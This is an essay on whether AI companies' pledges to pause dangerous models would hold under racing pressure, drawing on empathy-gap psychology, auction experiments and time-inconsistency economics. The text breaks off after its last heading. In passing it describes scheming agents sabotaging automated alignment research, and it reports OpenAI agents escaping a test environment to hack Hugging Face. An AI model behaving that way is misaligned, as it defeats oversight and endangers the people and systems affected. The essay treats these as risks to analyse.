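# Will commitments made in calm times hold in an AI crunch?

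## Promises made in advance, and the conditions that would test them

An advance commitment is a promise about what one will do if a particular situation arises. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a number of them, mostly promises to pause, delay or add safeguards if a model turns out to be dangerous. They make these promises in fairly calm conditions, while the danger is hypothetical and stopping requires no sacrifice. They would have to keep them in an AI crunch, a period when AI advances very fast, safety problems left for later can no longer be put off, and people must make urgent decisions while competing with rivals. The leading companies' plans for making very powerful AI safe depend on the promises holding in those conditions.

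### The plan, and the promise inside it

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, including in situations its training did not cover. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

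The companies plan to hand much of the remaining work to AI. They would build systems that can do alignment research, check that those systems are trustworthy, and use them to make their more powerful successors safe. The interviewer Rob Wiblin describes this as the safety plan of every major AI company and says it sounds circular.

The plan to have AIs do alignment research has a serious argument behind it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that an AI able to do this research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they can also build these AI researchers, which can then help them finish much faster. It may also be that people can't do it on their own, and that using AI researchers is the only way. But even good automated researchers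 may run out of time, so Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues that "capability restraint", meaning holding back from building more capable systems, remains extremely important.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) sets out the plan. A company starts with an AI agent, N, that it trusts. Human researchers and many copies of N study how to align the next, more capable agent, N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability, given all the evidence, that N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys N+1, which then helps to assess N+2, and so on.

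The plan then depends on the company holding back agent N+1 when the estimate is not good enough, even with the research unfinished and a more capable system within reach. Without that advance commitment, the plan amounts to building ever stronger systems and hoping nothing goes wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways for the plan to fail, and a promise to stop helps much more with one than with the other two. In the first, researchers fail to find a way to align the next agent and know that they have failed. The promise is then the main safeguard against a dangerous deployment. In the second, the evidence looks good because of errors that nobody has noticed, so everyone sincerely believes that the system passed and sees no reason to stop. In the third, a scheming agent commits sabotage, and the promise doesn't help while the sabotage stays hidden. Even a perfectly kept promise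 would therefore leave a large part of the risk in place. Much of the evidence will probably also be mixed, and people will be able to read it either way.

The company may also face this choice more than once, and a promise that is fairly reliable on any one occasion can be much less reliable over a whole crunch. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence falls short at five points in the sequence, and each time there is a 90% chance that the company holds back. If those chances are independent, the probability that it holds back all five times is only 59%.

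In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI writes that automated research could help solve alignment. It admits that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. It also promises to slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot safeguard.

### How much of the research AI already does

The question matters now because AI systems already do a fair amount of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that the company's model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

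OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish a research task with no human help. A second instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

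METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the only close outside study of Anthropic's internal data, over about 11 weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the gain (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

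The closest thing to a test of the alignment plan itself is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 and describes in *When AI builds itself*. Human researchers and Claude agents each worked on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had a numerical score to improve, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. That human work is close to what worries Bowkis and colleagues, who expect AI researchers to go wrong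 mainly on tasks where success is hard to define and human judges are unreliable.

### The parts of a promise

A pause pledge is an advance commitment to stop or delay training or releasing AI models under stated conditions. An if-then commitment also names the required safeguards, in the form "If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or we delay." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment with an example that this section also uses.

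The worry in the example is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The company therefore names a trigger for its commitment (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire"), which here is a model's ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Until the company can meet both conditions, it neither deploys nor keeps the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

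Somebody has to decide whether the trigger condition has been met, and that is hard to test. The ideal test would give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails those is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer and acting when the capability seems near. That is sensible, but it requires the company to stop while the danger is still open to dispute.

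The trigger for a commitment can be something other than a dangerous ability. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits, using measurements that include pretraining loss (roughly, how badly a model predicts text before its later training). Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could presumably stay within a limit based on loss alone while its models kept improving.

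The broader promises are looser. OpenAI has promised to stop when it finds the risk unacceptable, and Pachocki's essay commits the company to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In both cases the company itself decides when to act. According to Wiblin, no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety work in a crunch.

It also matters what a pause covers, because computing power can move to models outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work on that model further. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week,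 but researchers used more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a promise no longer applies. The company in Karnofsky's example might add that it will not wait if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Such a clause makes the promise less like a unilateral commitment, which a company keeps whatever its rivals do, and more like a contingent one, which binds it only if they do the same. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. A regulator's power to fine the company heavily for early release would be an example.

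Karnofsky notes that if-then commitments appeal partly because people can agree on them without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Someone who expects the trigger condition to be met soon gets safeguards, while someone who thinks it never will be gives up little by agreeing. The drawback is that the sceptic may have signed without seriously considering what they would have to give up to keep the promise.

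### What a crunch would add

The most obvious pressure on these promises comes from close rivals. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they turned to the government because "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone. Each company expects to lose if it slows alone, even though all of them might be safer if they all slowed down.

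Money is also a temptation to break commitments. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story of AI's success. But an argument from safety may be even harder to resist. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other people's dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular and points out that Pachocki also wants the industry to slow down. If the argument is right, though, a company that pauses gives up some safety as well as some revenue, and its most conscientious staff may be among those who want to continue.

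The remaining pressure is a sense of emergency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". That alarm accompanied a pause, and company leaders called for a slowdown in the autumn, so urgency does not always make people rush, though it does leave them less time to think. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, told Wiblin that the window between AI that automates AI research and AI that nobody can control might last 12 months, two years or six years.

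### Four ways to break a promise

Suppose tests show that the company's newest model can coach a novice through making a weapon. Adequate safeguards are six months away, and a rival is two months behind the company. The company releases the model anyway. There are at least four ways this could have happened.

The managers' wants may have changed. While calm, they sincerely cared more about preventing a massacre than about keeping their lead. Under pressure, the fear of losing outweighs that concern, though they may bitterly regret this a year later. Psychologists call the mistake behind such promises a hot-cold empathy gap. People in a calm, "cold" state mispredict what they would want or do in a "hot" state of fear, rivalry, craving or anger, and people in a hot state make the same mistake about cold ones.

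A company can also break a promise when nobody's wants have changed. Making the promise brought it benefits, such as goodwill from regulators and job applicants. By the time the promise has to be kept, the company already has those benefits and can only lose by keeping it, so calm managers with the same values as before work this out and break it. Economists call a plan dynamically inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to act.

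The promise may also have been a mistake. Perhaps researchers have since learned that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, which advice cannot supply, so reaching the trigger does not signal great danger. OpenAI leaves room for this when it writes that its view of the necessary safeguards may change as it learns more. This is reasonable, but OpenAI could use it to justify almost any later retreat.

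A promise can also fail without anyone changing their mind, if the people who made it no longer make the decisions. The executive who drafted it may have left, or the safety team may have lost an argument with the board.

The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. A compulsory waiting period could help managers who are panicking. It would do little about managers who have calmly worked out that breaking the promise is in their interest, because they will reach the same conclusion next month. Somebody has to change their incentives, with a penalty or with a deal under which the rival also stops. If the promise was a mistake, a penalty does harm by holding the company to it, and the company needs a good escape clause or an honest review instead. If the people who made the promise have left, how well they knew themselves hardly matters, and the promise has to be written into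 something that outlasts them, such as a law, a contract or the company's charter.

These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company in any of these positions will probably announce that circumstances have changed. New information is the most respectable reason to give, so companies have a motive to give it even when it isn't the real one. A rough check is whether the company could have foreseen the new circumstance when it made the promise. A discovery about laboratory skills would count as new information but the existence of competitors would not, which is relevant to cases such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge.

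Much of the disagreement about advance commitments in AI is about which of these failures to expect. On one view, calm people misjudge how they will choose under pressure, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what they will do. On another, promisers may foresee the crunch accurately and still break their word, because that will by then be the rational choice. Critics of rigid promises think keeping them can do more harm than breaking them, for instance when the facts have changed or when only the careful companies stop. Others think promises survive a crisis if someone has ensured beforehand that breaking them would hurt the promiser or be impossible.

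## The view that calm people misjudge how they will choose under pressure

Anyone who promises to stop in a future emergency has to guess what they will want when it comes. The psychological case against relying on such promises is that people guess badly, usually by expecting to want much the same things as they do now. A company's leaders could sincerely pledge to pause, foresee the close rivals and the money at stake, and still underestimate how much these pressures would influence them.

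### Hot states and cold states

Much of this case goes back to George Loewenstein, who works on economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups hunger, thirst, pain, craving, sexual desire, moods and emotions together as "visceral factors". Each is unpleasant (or occasionally pleasant) in itself and changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger makes food more attractive, for example, and anger makes aggression more attractive. Unlike tastes, these states come and go quickly with circumstances.

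These feelings do little harm when they are weak. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early. As the feelings get stronger, attention narrows to whatever would relieve them immediately, and people become more selfish. Loewenstein retells a friend's account of a transatlantic flight that suddenly dived. Only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and passengers struggled over them. Loewenstein suspects that even those who grabbed a mask meant for a neighbour's child knew they were violating their own moral code.

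Loewenstein argues that calm people mostly don't see all this coming, so they don't allow for it. He uses a 1984 study of childbirth as an example. The researcher, Christensen-Szalanski, asked pregnant women whether they would want anaesthesia, and a majority said they would rather avoid it. Most of them changed their minds, but only after labour began, and this included women who had given birth before.

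Loewenstein distinguishes two mistakes that affect promises in opposite ways. Calm people give little weight to how they will feel later, so they are willing to bind themselves. They put the alarm clock across the room with no sympathy for how they will feel when they have to get up. But they also underestimate how much that feeling will change what they do, so they may not see why the clock needs to be across the room. In AI, companies would then make pledges readily but enforce them weakly.

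Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt found a related problem in 2009, which they called restraint bias. Across four studies, people overestimated their ability to control their impulses, and those who overestimated it most exposed themselves to more temptation. Among recovering smokers, this led to more relapses four months later. An AI company confident that it can stop before reaching a dangerous point may likewise be less cautious about approaching it.

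The empathy gap also leads people in a heated state to misjudge what they will want once they are calm. Hungry shoppers buy food they won't want after dinner. Somebody caught up in a race may likewise do something irreversible because they cannot imagine that winning will later matter less to them.

### A formula for the mistake

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this into a simple model. They assume that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far:

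predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility here is how much something is worth to the person, and α is the strength of the bias, from 0 (the person predicts their future feelings perfectly) to 1 (they expect to feel exactly as they do today).

Suppose that staying ahead of a rival is worth 10 to a company's leaders during a race and 2 when they are calm, and that α is 0.7. While calm, they predict that it will be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 during the race, so a penalty of 6 for breaking the pledge looks sufficient. When the race comes, staying ahead is worth 10, which exceeds the penalty, so they break the pledge. They expected to value the lead more than they did when they signed, but their estimate was less than half the actual value.

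In the model, people under pressure also misjudge how they will later feel about the decision. They expect to value the lead at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 once they are calm, which is more than the penalty of 6, so they expect to be glad of their choice. When they do calm down, they value the lead at 2, which is less than the penalty.

In the example, α has to be above 0.5, because with a weaker bias the leaders would see that a penalty of 6 was too little. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that allows a rough estimate of α in practice. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The buyers, who were paid for accuracy, guessed that the sellers would ask $4.39. Those figures give an α of about 0.44, and the sellers' guesses about the buyers give about 0.46. At 0.45, the calm leaders would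 predict 6.4 and reject the penalty of 6, though they would still wrongly think a penalty of 7 was enough. This suggests a smaller mistake than the example assumes, but the estimate is only suggestive because these people were predicting what others would do.

The size of the bias may vary from one situation to another. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that someone could predict their own thirst well and the pull of cocaine addiction badly. They also mention that a person can know about the bias in general and still fall for it each time. A shopper who knows that hunger makes them overbuy may feel sure that today's basket is reasonable. They can still adopt a rule against shopping while hungry. Similarly, reading the psychology might help leaders write a better pledge even if it didn't help them choose well under pressure.

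### Smokers, snacks and memory

The cleanest test of a cold-to-hot gap uses people who know the hot state well. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how much they would value smoking during a later session in which they would again be craving. Another made the same prediction while their craving was low. A comparison group attended only a high-craving session. The smokers who predicted while calm underestimated how much they would value smoking, but those who predicted while craving did not. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, since all of them presumably knew what craving a cigarette was like.

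Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions at once on 200 employees in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked them to choose between fruit and junk food such as chocolate bars or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The delivery would also come at one of those two times, and people knew which. The percentages choosing junk food were:

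| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but not enough. If the choices made in matching states reveal what people really want, those who had just eaten underestimated their later demand for junk food by 22 percentage points, and those who were hungry overestimated theirs by 16. Treating the percentages as utilities, which is crude, gives an α between about 0.3 and 0.4.

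A week later the researchers let everyone choose again on the spot. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to junk food, and only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, explains this better than an empathy gap does, and Read and van Leeuwen don't present it as a dramatic empathy gap. Even people who were hungry on both occasions switched, although they had known how the hunger would feel. Most of the broken resolutions therefore did not come from poor self-knowledge, and a more accurate forecast would not have prevented them.

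The original choice still seemed to have some effect, as people who had planned on fruit were more likely to end up with it. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people who promise themselves to behave well are somewhat more likely to do so. They noticed the pattern only after the fact, though, and some of those people may simply have liked fruit.

People may fail to learn from the last time partly because they remember the event but cannot recall the feeling. In a study of pain memories that Loewenstein cites, 41% of subjects had no recall of the sensation, and none could re-experience it. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren et al., 2006) found that people's explanations of past behaviour also depend on how they feel now. Tired people blamed fatigue for a poor performance, while rested people underestimated its role and looked for other causes. This happened whether they were judging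 themselves or somebody else, and telling them to correct for it did not help. If the same holds for companies, calm observers will blame a broken pledge on bad character, and the next leaders, who think well of their own characters, will conclude that they would keep their own pledges.

*fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* lists studies that found similar gaps for thirst, embarrassment at performing in public, social pain and heroin addiction. Most of these experiments tested a new feeling, and few closely repeated an earlier one. Loewenstein was often among the researchers. The studies make it likely that the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. There is at least one exception. People expect to get used to noise, but in some studies it irritates them more over time, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

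### Bidding against a rival

Auctions are closer to a technology race than snack choices are, because bidders often set a limit in advance and then meet a rival who pushes them past it. In 2005 Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience put bidders into a state of "competitive arousal", in which they decide less carefully and want to win for its own sake.

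Scientific American's *Meeting Your Match* describes one of their experiments. Participants imagined bidding for a one-of-a-kind item on which they had agreed to spend at most $150. In the final round, some were told they had eight competitors left and others that they had one. All then heard that a competitor had bid $150. Those facing a single rival reported more excitement and anxiety, and were far more likely to exceed the limit. This result is relevant to an industry with a few closely matched leaders. But the auction was imaginary, and a bidder with one opponent left may reasonably think that one more bid will win.

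Real auctions give this view some support. In 1999 Chicago auctioned decorated fibreglass cows for charity, and the 65 in the live sale fetched an average of $32,300 each, against an estimate of $4,081. That proves little, since the buyers were giving to charity and the estimates may just have been poor. Better evidence comes from *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000), which reports that bidders tended to break their own limits near the end and when few rivals remained, as competitive arousal predicts. However, prices also tend to reach people's limits late in an auction, which weakens the evidence from timing.

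Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, measured the motives of online bidders during auctions and found that their wish to win was strongest when they faced both a head-to-head rival and a deadline. Malhotra then varied the emails that told people they had been outbid. Wording that emphasized the competition led to more bids, but only when rivalry and time pressure were both present, as they would be in an AI crunch.

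Arousal can raise bids even when it comes from something unrelated to the auction. In *Auction Fever*, Adam, Ku and Lux (2019) had some participants do a rushed, competitive matching task to energizing music while others did an easier one to soothing music. Heart measurements from 118 people confirmed that the rushed group was more aroused. That group then made higher sealed bids for jars of coins, although the effect on final prices was only marginally significant. In another of their experiments, participants were unaware that unrelated arousal had affected them.

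Economists still dispute whether auction fever exists, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* sets out an alternative explanation, that bidders treat a rival's bid as information about what the item is worth. An AI company might similarly take a competitor's decision to press ahead as evidence that the danger is smaller than it thought. That could be a mistake, but not one caused by a hot state. Arousal also doesn't always make people act hastily. According to *Going, going, gone*, it led bidders to wait longer in fast Dutch auctions, where the price falls until somebody accepts it.

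The experiment most like a pause pledge comes from Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*. They auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four students. The top two bidders both had to pay their bids, but only the highest bidder got the money. The winning bid went above 10 francs in six of seven student groups, and in four of seven groups of experienced executives on a management course. With so few groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between executives and students, but it gives no sign that managerial experience protects against overbidding.

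Hafenbrädl and Woike then asked 28 other students to imagine how the auction would go and set themselves a limit. The limit stayed on the screen and turned red when they passed it, but they could still keep bidding. Most chose 10 francs or less. Eleven of the 28 broke their own limit, five of the seven groups went above 10 francs, and one pair of bidders drove the price to 111 francs. In a smaller online version with a 50-cent prize, 73% of those who set a limit exceeded it. A further experiment with about 1,000 people confirmed that setting a limit did not prevent escalation. Earlier studies had found that such limits help people stop putting more money into a failing investment when they have no rival, so competition seems to matter.

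The hot state may not explain this overbidding, because the rules set a trap for calm people too. A student who has bid 9.75 francs and sees a rival bid 10 loses 9.75 by stopping. Bidding 10.25 costs only a quarter of a franc overall if the rival then gives up. In an ordinary auction, where losers pay nothing, students faced the same kind of rivals and clock, and only two of them overbid, by half a franc at most. The heavy losses appeared only when losers also had to pay. AI companies are in a similar position, because a company that drops out cannot recover most of what it has spent on training.

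Two further results suggest that players' choices were not purely calculated. Asking online players to picture that exact moment in advance did not make them more careful. Players who bid more also reported more positive feelings afterwards, such as excitement and determination, while the link between higher bids and distress was not statistically significant. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a hot state in an AI company might look more like enthusiasm than panic.

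Experience and warnings did help. Among students who had already been through the auction once, only one group in seven went above 10 francs on the second attempt. Showing newcomers a table of what earlier groups had lost worked about as well by that measure. Loewenstein is more pessimistic about learning, and told Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022) that people keep mispredicting however often their feelings change. The auction's lesson may be unusually easy to learn because the losses are immediate and countable.

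Hafenbrädl and Woike think the table worked by giving people a reason not to get heated in the first place. But 82% of those who saw it still bid, about the same share as without it, and they stopped sooner. This is mildly encouraging for companies that are already racing, though there is no table of earlier AI crunches to show them.

### From bidders to boards

A decision to hold back an AI model differs from all of these choices. It will probably take weeks and involve many people, and they will be tempted by money, status and perhaps a belief that the world needs their model, which are not much like hunger.

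The best reason to doubt that the results transfer is probably that visceral states fade with time, which is why high-pressure salespeople insist on a signature today. A board that meets several times over six weeks has time to calm down between meetings. Organisations can keep the pressure up, though. Loewenstein points out that labour negotiators often bargain around the clock as a strike deadline approaches, although the last sessions rarely produce new information. He suggests that both sides may expect tired people to concede more. A crunch in which a rival releases a new model every few weeks could have the same effect without anyone planning it.

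A group has the advantage that its members can be in different states, so an outside director may be calm while the research team is desperate to continue. But Loewenstein thinks people misjudge others' hot states much as they misjudge their own, so a calm director writing the rules in advance may still underestimate what the staff will feel. Groups can also become heated together. Ku cites a 1981 review by Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, which found that groups and whole organisations, like individuals, process less information and tighten control under threat. This supports the reply that fear acts on groups, but doesn't show whether a frightened company would rush ahead or stop.

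CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything* gives competitive arousal as one reason executives overpay for acquisitions. In 2006 Boston Scientific beat Johnson & Johnson in a bidding war for the medical-device maker Guidant, and its board did not stop it from paying so much that its share price fell by almost a third. But a bad deal is weak evidence of a hot state, because companies can also have cold reasons to overpay, such as keeping an asset from a competitor or building a reputation for not backing down. Hafenbrädl and Woike ran laboratory experiments partly because real cases are easy to explain after the fact.

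Money may well produce a smaller empathy gap than bodily feelings do. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* assumes that people mispredict their disgust at bad food more than their dislike of paying. Status might be more potent. *Pyrrhic victories* argues that desire for status drives costly competitive behaviour, though its experiment on the Stanford-Berkeley rivalry kept only 40 participants, all men. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) links rivalry to greater risk-taking, through physical arousal and a focus on possible gains. The fear of losing a lead is itself an emotion and fits Loewenstein's definition, even if the lead consists of money and prestige.

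None of these experiments followed an organisation through weeks of pressure to see whether it kept a promise, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely a pause pledge is to hold. They are still good reason to discount a company's confidence in its own future restraint, and to expect little from self-imposed limits that nobody enforces. I would put less weight on the idea that executives would feel something like a craving.

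 The mug experiment may be a better guide to them than the smokers are.

Even without strong emotion, people fail to predict how much more they will value something once they own it. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people imagined owning a coffee mug and named the price at which they would sell it. When they actually had the mug, they wanted significantly more. The model also applies to habits. Someone who gets used to a higher standard of living comes to value income more than they expected. A company that does not yet have a lead could make the same mistake when it promises to give one up, as could employees who have not yet become rich.

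People also overestimate how much a loss will hurt. Assistant professors expected their tenure decision to affect their happiness more than it had affected former assistant professors. AI leaders who dread coming second may likewise overestimate how bad they would feel, although this doesn't change what a reckless winner might do to everyone else.

Attachment of this kind does not fade quickly, so a compulsory waiting period would do little to weaken it. A company that broke its pledge for this reason could publish a revised policy after months of orderly discussion, and it would not look as if it had lost control.

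## The view that breaking the promise will be the rational choice

A company can also break a promise to pause when its leaders are calm and foresaw everything correctly. Economists have two explanations. One is present bias, which can make a sacrifice the leaders approved in advance seem too great when the time comes to make it. The other is that the company benefits from the promise before it has to keep it.

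### A pause that always looks better next time

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether somebody who draws up the best possible spending plan will stick to it when free to reconsider. He showed that they will generally abandon it, even if their income and desires turn out as they expected, unless they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so the person keeps to the plan. Otherwise, the relative importance of the two years changes as they approach, and the plan no longer seems best.

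The usual formula for this today comes from Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), who adapted it from earlier work on how generations treat each other:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what a person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what they get in later periods. δ represents ordinary patience and discounts later periods at a constant rate. β further reduces the value of all later periods by the same factor. The person's plans are consistent if β is 1, but a lower β gives them a present bias. Laibson uses a β of 0.6 in an illustration.

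Take β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and suppose that a pause costs a company 10 when it happens and brings 15 in the following period by reducing danger. One period ahead, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the company values the pause at 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = +3 and sincerely promises it. When the time comes, only the benefit is still discounted, so the pause is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1 and the company breaks its promise.

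A company that postpones the pause may not think it is breaking its promise, because a pause in the next period still looks worth +3. Strotz mentions the drinker who decides that "the next one is the last one", and a company could decide the same about each new model.

As with the office workers' snacks, better self-knowledge would not be enough, because a company that understood its bias perfectly would still value the full pause at −1 on the day. Strotz thought that someone who understands their bias has two rational options. They can bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Under consistent planning, a modest pledge can achieve more than an ambitious one. For example, our company might promise a smaller pause that costs 4 and brings 7. In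 advance, it values this at +1.8, less than the +3 of the full pause, but on the day the smaller pause is still worth +0.2, so the company goes through with it.

Present bias threatens only some promises. Suppose a pause costs the company 10 and, on the day, the company discounts the benefit to 0.6 of its value. It will then pause if the benefit is above 10/0.6, or about 16.7. It would never have promised to pause for a benefit below 10, so the promise fails only when the benefit is between 10 and about 16.7. A company convinced that it was about to cause a catastrophe would stop. But the benefit of a pause is roughly the harm multiplied by the probability that the pause prevents it, so when people dispute the evidence, the expected benefit can easily be moderate even if the harm is very large.

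Whether companies have a present bias is less clear. Strotz wrote that the decision-maker "may be a firm or an individual", but his explanation of the bias is about people. He supposed that most of us are born with it and that parents train some of it out of us. A company that can borrow and lend at market interest rates has a good reason to discount the future at a constant rate.

Changes of leadership could have a similar effect, though. Strotz imagines a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate and is known to be the next to die. Each brother weighs the brothers' interests differently, so the plan changes whenever control passes on, even though none of them has changed his mind. An AI company's chief executive, investors and board may likewise care about different dates, and control may pass between them during a crunch.

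### When the benefit comes first

The other kind of inconsistency can arise without bias or a change of leaders. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assumed a government that has a fixed, agreed objective and knows exactly what effects its actions will have. They showed that if this government does what is best at each moment, it ends up worse off than if it had been tied to a rule. The finding helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that, surprisingly, the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

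"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses exist, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed that the government would never do this, they would stay away. Because they can see that it will, they move in, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

An expected future policy affects what people do beforehand, and a good plan takes this effect into account. But when the time comes to act, the effect is in the past and is no longer a reason to carry out the policy. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem is "not due to myopia", because the policymaker may be considering the entire future.

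An AI company could face the same problem with a pause pledge. Suppose the company gains trust worth 4 if people believe its pledge. If the trigger comes, pausing loses the company 6 but gives it a benefit of 5 from lower risk.

| | Trust | Cost of pausing | Risk avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, no pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed pledge, kept | 4 | −6 | 5 | +3 |
| Believed pledge, broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

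If a pledge to pause earns a company trust worth 4, and pausing would later lose it 6 but save 5, then making and keeping the pledge leaves the company 3 better off than never promising. But once it has the trust, it does better by 1 if it breaks the pledge. Outsiders can do the same calculation. If they do, they won't believe the pledge, so the company will gain no trust and end up with 0 instead of 3.

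If breaking the pledge also carried a penalty slightly greater than 1, the company would pause when the trigger came, and outsiders would believe the pledge from the start. The company would get its 3 and never incur the penalty, so it should be willing to give up almost 3 to have someone impose it. Writing the penalty into a contract may not be enough, since US courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's actual losses, as Laibson notes.

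The argument depends on outsiders being hard to fool. If they believe the pledge without checking the company's incentives, the company gets the payoff of 4, breaks its word and has no reason to ask for a penalty. Kydland and Prescott assume that people have some idea, though not a perfect one, of how policymakers will react. That assumption is reasonable for tax rates, which people have watched governments change many times, but less so for a pause pledge, because the public has seen few events that would trigger one and cannot see most of what a company knows about its models. So a company that resists penalties might be confident that people already trust it, or might privately doubt that the pledge is worth keeping.

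Inconsistency doesn't make every promise of this kind fail. Once somebody has invented a drug, everyone else would benefit from canceling the patent and letting others copy it. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people take this idea seriously, because everyone sees that it would discourage future inventors. They recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". The exception makes sense for monetary policy, but a pause pledge is a rule for emergencies, so the same exception would remove most of its force.

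### A rival who carries on

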